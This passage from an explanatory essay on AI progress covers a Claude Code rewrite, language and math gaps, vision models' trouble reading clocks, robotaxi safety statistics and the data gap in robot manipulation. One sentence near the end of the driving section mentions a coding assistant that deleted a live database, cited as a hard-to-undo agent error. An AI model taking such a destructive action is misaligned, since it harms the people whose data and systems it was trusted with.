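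The programmer Willison (2026) gives the cost as about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. The rewritten program has run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since June. It starts 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the change, which is a good result for a rewrite. The project is weaker evidence about designing new software, where nobody has yet settled what the program should do.

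Claude Code's users received the new version of Bun in an ordinary update. Language models spread just as easily, because developers run them on their own servers and users need only a browser. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022. Mathematicians have also been quick to adopt AI. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose contributions from AI, and that the true share is probably much higher. Easy delivery explains rapid adoption better than rapid improvement, but it also brings in revenue for further training and exposes a model's mistakes to many people.

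### Weak spots within language

Models tend to do worse in languages with less text to learn from. In 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in English and in machine translations. The model scored 85.5% in English, 76.5% in Icelandic and 62.0% in Telugu. Telugu has more than 80 million speakers and Icelandic fewer than 400,000, so the number of speakers doesn't explain the difference. Translation errors may account for some of the gap, and newer models have probably narrowed it. Still, a model has fewer training examples in a language that people seldom write online, and it has to rely more on what it learned from English.

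Within mathematics, AI models are weaker at explanation. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that anyone can follow it. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologised that one of the pair's three September papers was "AI slop". Alon and colleagues likewise found part of the unit distance argument needlessly subtle. In each case the model did better at the part that a program could check. This comparison is not entirely fair, because people also struggle to explain long proofs, but unlike a comparison between mathematics and law, it holds the subject constant.

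In law, a program can confirm that a cited case exists, but not that an argument is persuasive. A court's verdict may take years, and it depends on the facts, the judge and the opposing lawyers as well as the argument. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that such slow and unclear feedback could limit progress. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from each result, but no model can write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good.

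### Closed and open domains

This point is part of Narayanan's argument about closed and open domains. A closed domain, such as chess, has a complete set of rules, while an open one, such as law or scientific research, keeps producing situations that no rule covers. He argues that AI researchers have often wrongly expected success in closed domains to carry over to open ones. Reasoning programs of the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks but failed on real problems, and IBM's Watson excelled in demonstrations but disappointed in practice. He thinks AI that can replace experts in open domains is still a long way off because it faces the same limits as human experts, such as slow feedback and incomplete knowledge, though he allows that a breakthrough could prove him wrong.

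The mathematics of 2026 does not fit neatly into either category. A chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves, while a mathematician can use ideas from any field, as OpenAI's model did with the unit distance problem. Yet a finished proof is either valid or not. Progress seems to depend on whether someone can check the result quickly and reliably, even if the range of possible approaches is open-ended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, makes the same distinction in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, a task with no obvious test of success.

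Evidence from professional work supports a weaker version of Narayanan's claim. The models that Hong tested fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, while OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the company's shorter research tasks without help. That rate is too low for the agents to replace the researchers, but it shows that they can succeed outside closed domains. The same agents failed most of the complex coding tasks, so working in code doesn't guarantee success. Both companies study AI, and their work is probably closer to what developers train models on than law or medicine is.

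Some work that once needed slow human judgement can also become quick to check automatically. Mathematicians used to rely on referees, who could take months to check a long proof. Models can now translate some proofs within hours into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This works because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step, whereas lawyers have no comparable agreement about what makes an argument persuasive.

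## Why does machine vision no longer lead, and where does it still fail?

Around 2012, image recognition had the advantages that mathematics and programming have now. Researchers had many examples, and a program could score each answer immediately. The field became the first great success of modern neural networks. Language later overtook it, largely because models could train on unlabeled text, whereas people had to label photographs by hand, and a label leaves out most of what a picture shows. Machines now match people at naming the object in a photograph, but they are much less reliable when the answer depends on an exact position, count or angle.

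### Labelled photographs and graphics processors

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. They gathered pictures from the internet and paid people online to check what each one showed. A yearly contest based on it gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and then tested their programs on new ones. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and it counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

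In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%. It learned its visual features from the photographs, while the runner-up, at 26.2%, relied on features people had designed, such as particular kinds of edge and corner. Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Visual General Intelligence*, call AlexNet's success the turning point that brought in the deep learning era. By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.6%, below the roughly 5% that one trained person had managed in an informal trial.

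Networks of this kind dated from the 1980s, but they needed more examples and more arithmetic than anyone could then provide. AlexNet's first layer compares each of 96 small patterns with the image at 3,025 positions. Each comparison takes 363 multiplications, or about 105 million per photograph. The multiplications don't depend on one another's results, so a graphics processor, a chip designed to compute many pixels at once, can do thousands of them at the same time. AlexNet's creators, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

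The labels that made this possible also limited what a network could learn. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so all 1.2 million labels would fit in 1.5 megabytes. The label "clock" is correct whatever time the clock shows, so a network can label the image correctly without learning to tell the time. Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind notes in his part of the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues that such networks take shortcuts, answering "cow" whenever there is grass in the picture.

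### A forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The inference seemed natural because radiologists interpret medical images and neural networks were improving quickly at interpreting images.

Ten years later, hospitals still want radiologists. The journalist Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. US regulators had by then cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Most check one kind of scan for a few kinds of finding, and their accuracy often drops at hospitals that did not supply the training images.

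Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, overseeing scans and teaching. Software that did all the interpretation would therefore still have left them with almost two-thirds of their working hours to fill, and faster readings can lead doctors to order more scans.

Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The employment figures don't refute that narrower claim, because they measure deployment, and rules about liability and insurance can keep a doctor in charge of a scan that software reads well. But a result about images could not justify the advice to stop training radiologists, which assumed that software could do the whole job.

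### How a language model receives an image

AlexNet could only pick a category. To build a model that can answer questions about a picture, developers now connect an image network to a language model. For example, LLaVA-1.5, an openly published model from 2023, shrinks the image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. The image network, called a vision encoder, turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers that also reflects the surrounding patches. A smaller network converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, so the model can process them like 576 extra tokens in the question. Newer models accept larger images but commonly use the same basic design, though companies seldom publish the details of their best systems.

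Shrinking an image destroys some detail. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to less than 400, a clock hand that was 10 pixels thick becomes less than one pixel thick.

The encoder's training can cause further loss of visual detail. Developers often train encoders to match pictures with their captions, but "a station clock" is a good caption at any hour, and "birds on a wire" suits five birds or six. Such training does little to make an encoder represent angles and counts in a form that is easy to use. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) suspected that models also struggle because the encoder typically processes the image without any information about the question. It therefore can't give more weight to the clock's hands when someone asks for the time.

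### Reading clocks

Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, in September 2025. It asks four questions about each of 180 clock faces. The model must first say whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, what time it shows. It must then add or subtract some time, rotate a hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone. The best of the first 11 models tested read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, models that read a clock correctly almost always answered the follow-up questions correctly too, so their difficulty was reading the clock rather than the arithmetic.

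Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-5.4, which led in March 2026, scored about 50%, the figure given in Stanford HAI's AI Index. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 8.9%, despite its long time horizon on software tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7% by mid-September, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the best score may now be higher. At 66.7%, a model still misreads clocks more than three times as often as people do.

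Stanford HAI reports that the median error in reading clocks is one to three hours for models and three minutes for people. Coarse image patches might explain an error of a minute or two, but they can't easily explain an error of hours. Suppose a clock fills a 336-pixel image divided into patches 14 pixels wide. The tip of a 120-pixel minute hand moves about 13 pixels a minute, slightly less than the width of a patch, while the tip of an 80-pixel hour hand moves 42 pixels an hour, or three patches.

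A model that confuses a clock's two hands can misread the time by hours. At 1:50, for example, the hour hand is almost at the 2 and the minute hand is at the 10, so a model that swaps them will answer roughly 10:09, more than three and a half hours off. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When they confused the hands, they also judged the hands' directions less accurately.

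Models may also favor the times that appear most often in pictures. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) finds that image generators tend to draw clocks at ten past ten, and links this to advertising photographs. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) provides evidence about reading clocks. It describes a generator that draws clocks at requested times, and its developers checked the drawings with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a small network built only to read clocks. The table shows how often each of the three read both hands as within 6° of the requested time.

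| Reader | Quarter-hour times | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Purpose-built network | 77.7% | 77.6% |

The small network rated the drawings equally accurate in both cases, so the general models probably misread many of the less common times. Some doubt remains because no person checked the drawings at those times. Still, a small network trained to read clocks seems to do so better than models that can write software for hours.

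### Counting where lines cross

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested models on images that contained little but simple geometry. In one task, they drew 1,800 images, each with a red and a blue line that ran from left to right and bent once in the middle, and asked whether the lines crossed zero, one or two times. Guessing would score 33%. GPT-4o scored 41.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four leading models tested, scored 75.4%. Accuracy was lower when the lines were close together. Across all seven such tasks, models trained to reason at length did no better than models without that training.

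They then looked for where the information was lost. In two small open models, they trained a very simple classifier on the encoder's output, without the language model. It counted the crossings with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoder's output therefore contained the information the task required, but the language model failed to use it. Nobody outside the companies can run this check on commercial models, and clean lines on a white background are easier to encode than a photograph of a station clock. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that cutting images into patches makes such tasks impossible.

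The most recent scores in Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on Blind (test)*, a list of published results, date from March 2026. Accuracy on line crossings was 73% with plain prompting and 90.5% with SEVEX, a method that adds visual aids to the image. The list does not name the underlying model, and the strongest models of late 2026 may not need such aids. Even with SEVEX, accuracy was only 62.8% at following coloured paths on a simplified subway map and 52.4% at counting overlapping shapes.

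### More training or a different kind of model?

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that ordinary research and engineering will probably fix vision within today's language-based models. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, compared with 88.9% for people. They also report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on an intelligence test made of visual patterns when they received the puzzles as text. A model that solves a puzzle as text but fails it as an image can reason well enough, so it is the model's perception that needs work.

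Results since then have mostly supported their view. ClockBench scores rose from 13.3% to 66.7% in a year. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model has to draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 interior photographs. Random answers score 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. Gemini 4 Carbon now equals the human score of 0.586.

High scores on older tests are weaker evidence of visual ability. Stanford HAI reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, almost equal to the best human expert. But Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues cite a finding that 42.9% of MMMU questions don't require the picture.

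Tools that let a model crop, enlarge or measure an image have given mixed results. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) provided such tools for 161 questions about scientific images, and the best model scored 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same, though Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. On the line-crossing test, the SketchPad method reduced accuracy from 73% to 33.3%, no better than guessing. Even with a tool that measures angles precisely, a model reading a clock still has to recognise which line is the hour hand.

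Kataoka and colleagues propose a different research programme in their August 2026 white paper. They ask whether learning from images, video and geometry could itself lead to general intelligence, much as predicting text produced abilities that nobody had trained for. They call the goal visual general intelligence and deliberately don't give it a single definition, because the contributors disagree about how to reach it.

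Geirhos favours large models that generate video. A network that classifies photographs can identify a cow from the grass around it and ignore the animal, but one that generates the scene must get the animal, the shadows and the motion right. Yuki Asano of the University of Technology Nuremberg wants a system that learns continuously from what it sees, as a baby does, and acquires language only later as a way to communicate. Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University doubts that vision alone will be enough and expects touch and sound to matter too.

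The best evidence for Geirhos's proposal comes from Veo 3, a video generator made by his employer, Google DeepMind. Researchers there gave it images with written instructions and examined more than 18,000 of the resulting videos. Without training for these tasks, Veo 3 could trace the edges of objects, simulate floating and solve some mazes. Specialised models still did better on most individual tasks, according to Stanford HAI.

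The encoder experiment is consistent with both positions. Khoja and Hiscott could say that the visual information is already there and the language model only needs training to use it. A supporter of the white paper could reply that a system organised around words handles geometry poorly and will need separate training for each new visual skill. The clock results give that reply some support, since training on artificial clocks did not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The reply would be stronger if a model trained mainly on video beat language-based models at visual tasks that were new to both.

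## Why did driverless cars arrive so much later than promised?

By the mid-2010s, experimental cars could drive through traffic for long stretches without help, and company leaders concluded that people would soon be able to stop driving. They underestimated how much work remained. To replace a driver, a car has to be safe over many millions of miles, including in situations so rare that engineers may not see them in years of testing.

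### Promises and outcomes

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made several of the best-known promises, but other companies made similar ones.

| Year | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began public rides with no employee in the car in January 2026 |
| 2016 | Ford: a taxi service in 2021 using cars with no steering wheel | Argo AI, the self-driving company that Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
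| 2016 | Lyft: self-driving cars will provide most of its rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| 2018 | Waymo: enough cars for a million trips a day in the early 2020s | About 51,000 trips a day in California in September 2026 |
| 2019 | Musk: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 |
| 2025 | Musk: 500 robotaxis by the end of the year | About 20 running without supervision in June 2026 |

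The last two outcomes come from Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* and Liu's (2026) *Driverless Robotaxi Service Unlocked Across Austin*, an article in a Chinese business newspaper. Tesla's fleet passed 500 cars within a year of the deadline, so its recent promises have missed by less than the early ones. Tesla has since promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

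These forecasts all failed, but some people in the industry were more careful. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, said in 2018 that self-driving cars would always have some constraints.

### Where cars now run without a driver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

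California publishes the most detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September. From July to September its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 47.9% of them without a rider. The cars still stay inside areas the company has mapped, and Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months before gradually returning to them from the end of July.

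Tesla has driven far fewer miles without anyone in the driver's seat. It reported 380,000 in July, "nearly 2 million" by the end of September and 10 million "autonomous" miles in early December. Kothari notes that the last figure may include supervised driving. But those miles could also all be driverless. *Tesla Speeds Up Its Break with the "Old Story"* (Su, 2026) reports that Tesla's driverless total was growing by a double-digit percentage each week, and growth of about 20% a week would turn 2 million into 10 million in nine weeks.

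Chinese companies run services of a similar size to Waymo's. Baidu's Apollo Go was providing more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, and Pony.ai charges for driverless rides in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Pony.ai's finance chief, Wang Haojun, said that cheap cars alone would not make a robotaxi business work, because charging, insurance, maintenance and remote staff are also expensive. Such costs can slow a company's expansion even if its cars drive well.

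All these services rely on remote workers. When a car is stuck or its software has low confidence in what to do next, a worker looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. The software usually keeps control of the steering and brakes. In March 2026, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reported that seven American companies had refused to disclose how often this happens. The California figures now show that Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in three months, or about once every 206 miles.

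A Waymo car can wait for an answer when it asks for help, so this doesn't mean that it would crash every 206 miles without help. Remote workers are also poorly placed to prevent a crash. Half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas, and the signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel one way, during which a car moving at 30 miles an hour covers more than three metres. Their advice can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

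Tesla's remote staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company, counts five crashes in which a remote worker was driving, three of them since Tesla removed its safety monitors. None of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Amazon's Zoox describes a remote worker driving. A car that sometimes needs a remote worker to drive it is less autonomous than one that needs only a remote worker's advice, even if both driver's seats are empty.

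### The rare-event problem

Early demonstrations misled people because you can learn very little about rare failures from a short trip. If a car completes a 10-mile route without a mistake, we can be 95% confident only that it averages fewer than about three mistakes every 10 miles. It might still need help several times on an ordinary commute. A person driving 13,500 miles a year at the average American death rate would average almost 7,000 years between fatal crashes.

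The rare-event problem is the difficulty of preparing a driverless car for many unusual situations that each seldom appear in training or testing. In October 2023, for example, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car in San Francisco operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but not with a person under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

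Each tenfold cut in failures takes new work. Suppose a car has 9 common faults that each appear once every 10,000 miles, 90 unusual faults that each appear once every million miles, and 900 rare faults that each appear once every 100 million miles. It fails about once every 1,000 miles. Fixing the 9 common faults reduces this to about once every 10,000 miles. The next tenfold cut requires fixing the 90 unusual faults, each of which takes 100 times as many miles to appear, on average.

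In practice, progress can be easier than this, because one improvement to a neural network may fix many faults at once. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer-vision work from 2017 to 2022, describes a "march of nines" in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Even at that rate, a car that works 99.9% of the time may be less than halfway to the reliability it needs.

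Rare events can also affect a whole fleet at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and the outage caused a surge in these requests. Remote help that works well for one car can fail when hundreds need it. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that more traffic jams followed on 4 July. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards intended to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

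### How many miles would prove that a fleet saves lives?

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars were safer than human drivers. They based this on the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven.

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*). We want *m* to be large enough that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of avoiding any deaths:

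e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3.0 / *r*

When *r* is 1.09 per 100 million miles, *m* is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the rate Waymo's fleet was adding miles in California in the summer of 2026, it would take about two years, so a large commercial service can collect evidence that a test programme could not.

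One death raises the distance the fleet must drive to support the same conclusion to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

A small number of miles therefore provides almost no evidence about death rates. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim that Tesla's AI chief made in July. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.004 deaths over that distance, so a fleet much more dangerous than human drivers would probably also have caused none.

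The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same, but companies keep changing the software, and a new version may remove old faults or add new ones. Combining miles from different versions is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last, but the mileage cannot prove that.

### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare them sooner. Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56 million miles without a human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That implies about two such crashes, compared with roughly a dozen for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 40% to 98%.

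Waymo has since applied similar methods to 271.3 million miles driven in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The 95% intervals are based on Waymo's crash counts and are somewhat too narrow because they treat the human figures as exact.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
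|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

The smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes makes sense if other drivers often hit Waymo cars from behind, since a car can do little to avoid that.

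The results depend partly on how Waymo estimates human crashes. It adjusts for the streets its cars use most, and it raises the human injury figure because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo's cars would still have fewer injury crashes, but the size of the advantage is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

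For their own comparison, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The figure is based on 64 crashes, which implies an interval of roughly 59% to 75% for the reduction. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, although the sample there was small.

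The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of the IIHS study. The study included no freeway driving, where people have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. Both limits also affect Waymo's injury figures.

None of these studies shows how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million that would be enough if nobody had died. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo did not cause that death, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include it. The national death rate is also too easy a standard, because it includes rural roads, which are deadlier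 per mile than city streets. The large drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely on the streets where Waymo drives, but it is much weaker evidence about freeways.

Tesla has no comparable record. Motorhead counts 24 crashes over Tesla's nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about 12 per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 18. Waymo's rate in California was 6.0 per million. The comparison is rough because the reports come from different regulators and cities, and many of the crashes were minor. Tesla's newer Cybercab, a taxi without pedals or a steering wheel, has added to the count, with eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). The crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) involved customers' cars with systems that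 a person was supposed to supervise, so they don't measure how the robotaxis perform alone.

### Maps and several sensors, or cameras and one network

Waymo and Tesla chose different designs. Waymo's cars use detailed maps and combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The map shows where lanes and traffic lights should be, so the software mainly has to identify what has changed. If a camera misses a pedestrian in the dark, lidar may still detect a solid object.

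The extra sensors help most when they fail at different times. If a camera and a lidar each missed one object in 1,000 and their failures were independent, they would both miss the same object only once in a million. Heavy rain can impair both, so the real benefit is smaller. The equipment also costs money, and the company has to map each area before it can offer rides there.

Tesla relies on cameras and an end-to-end neural network, which learns to turn images directly into driving decisions. The network learns largely from recordings of people driving, which Tesla can collect from its many customers. Su reports 1.74 million active subscriptions to the supervised version of the system. Because the system doesn't use detailed maps, it could in principle move to a new city with little preparation. But engineers find it harder to tell why a single network made a mistake, or whether retraining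 has fixed it without creating another.

Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, sees some evidence for the learning-based approach in Wayve, a British company that once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. That shows a system can drive in unfamiliar places, but a much longer record is needed to show that it can do so safely without anyone inside. So far Waymo's design has better evidence of safety, while Tesla's uses cheaper hardware and may be faster to bring to new cities. It is unclear how much of the difference in their records is due to lidar or maps, because Waymo also began years earlier and introduced driverless service more cautiously.

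### Will AGI be late for the same reason?

People who expect AGI to take a long time often compare it with driving, arguing that in both cases impressive demonstrations came long before reliability. Today's AI agents can finish long tasks but still fail unpredictably, much as the self-driving cars of 2015 could drive well for an afternoon but not reliably. Karpathy drew on his experience at Tesla when he predicted in October 2025 that AI agents would need about a decade to become dependable workers.

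The comparison overlooks that mistakes are easier to correct in office work than in driving. An employee can reject a bad draft, but a passenger cannot take back a bad turn after the car has crashed. Suppose a person takes 60 minutes to write a report and 10 minutes to check one written by an AI system. If half of the system's reports are usable and the person rewrites the rest, the average time is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes. The system saves time as long as more than one report in six is usable, but a car with that success rate would be too dangerous to ride in.

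Companies can sell language models long before the models are reliable, but robotaxi companies had to spend billions of dollars on safety before they could remove the driver and save on wages. This difference is a good reason to expect AI to spread through much office work faster than it spread through driving.

But plenty of office work is more like driving than drafting a report. An agent that pays invoices, changes a patient's prescription or updates a power station's software can do damage before anyone checks its work, as the coding assistant that deleted a live database did. Long tasks add to the risk, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and doesn't correct its mistakes will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Checking is also less dependable than in the 10-minute example, because people watch a system less closely when it is nearly always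 right, as happens in supervised driving.

AGI would have to do high-stakes work too, since people do a lot of it without supervision. The driving comparison is therefore a weak argument that AI will be slow to change office work in general, but a stronger argument that it will be slow to take over jobs where errors are hardest to undo. Robotaxi services show that even in those jobs, a system doesn't have to handle every situation alone. A car can usually stop and wait for a remote worker, and an agent processing insurance claims can do the same with a case it doesn't understand. A surgical robot can stop far less freely halfway through an operation.

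## Why do robots still struggle to handle objects?

A household robot has much less room for error than a self-driving car because it has to touch nearly everything it works with, rather than avoid it. A delivery robot 60 cm wide has 20 cm to spare on each side of a one-metre doorway, so it can be 10 cm off course and still get through. A gripper that opens to 10 cm has only 1.5 cm to spare on each side of a 7 cm glass. If it is 10 cm off, it misses the glass or knocks it over.

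In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) explain that robots already navigate commercially while most object handling stays in the lab, partly because a 10 cm error matters less in navigation. A robot can also correct its course as it crosses a room, but it cannot undo some handling mistakes, such as spilling water.

### From demonstration to movement

Training a robot to handle objects usually starts with a person operating it by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation. While the person uses the robot to fold a towel, for example, a computer records the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the commands that move the joints. A vision-language-action model (VLA) then learns to predict the commands from the images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "fold the towel".

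*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. Its developers began with a version of Google's Gemma 3 that has about 4 billion parameters and had already learned from images and text. They added a network about a fifth that size, called the action expert, which turns the larger model's internal representation of the scene into movements.

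The action expert predicts a short series of movements at once. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA built for a contest in simulated homes. Each series it predicts has 30 movements and lasts one second. The robot carries out some or all of the movements, takes new pictures and predicts again.

A model that simply learned the average demonstration would often fail. If half of the operators reach around a mug on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into the mug. Many VLAs avoid this with flow matching, which trains the action expert to turn random numbers into one plausible movement. The training procedure mixes a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ε*, in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

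*x* = *tε* + (1 − *t*)*a*

The network takes *x* and *t* as input and learns to predict the difference *ε* − *a*. Suppose the recorded movement is 4 cm to the left, the noise is 10 and *t* is 0.5. Then *x* is 7, and the correct difference is 6. When the robot is running, it has no recorded movement, so the network starts from pure noise, such as 10, and subtracts its predicted difference in several small steps until it reaches a movement near 4. Depending on the starting noise, the result can be the left-hand path or the right-hand one, but it is seldom the collision in between.

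Robots that learn by copying demonstrations are poorly prepared for their own mistakes. Skilled operators rarely drop things, so their recordings rarely show them picking something up again. Larchenko and colleagues found that many attempts ended after a single failed grasp. When they added recorded recoveries to the training data for turning on a radio, success rose from about 50% to 60–75%. Physical Intelligence trains its π0.7 model on failures as well as successes, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. These labels let an operator ask the model for a fast, high-quality attempt.

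### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots have far less training data than language models. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (August 2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of robot data reported at the time covered about one year. If it grew by one year of data each year, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

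The estimate roughly matches the 250,000 years given earlier for reading Llama 3's training text at eight hours a day. Someone who read without stopping would finish in a third of that time, about 83,000 years.

Teleoperation cannot easily close such a gap, because an operator who works for eight hours produces at most eight hours of data. Collecting a hundred thousand years of data, or about 877 million hours, would take some 440,000 operators a year of full-time work. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but robots can't use it as readily as language models use text, because flat video doesn't record how far each finger moved or how hard it pressed. Goldberg says that software cannot yet recover the movements from video precisely enough.

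The start-up Generalist has found a faster way to collect data. In April 2026 it introduced GEN-1, a robot model trained on more than 500,000 hours of physical activity, or about 57 years. Goldberg's 100,000 years is about 1,750 times as much. If the total grew tenfold every year, it would reach that amount in about 3.2 years.

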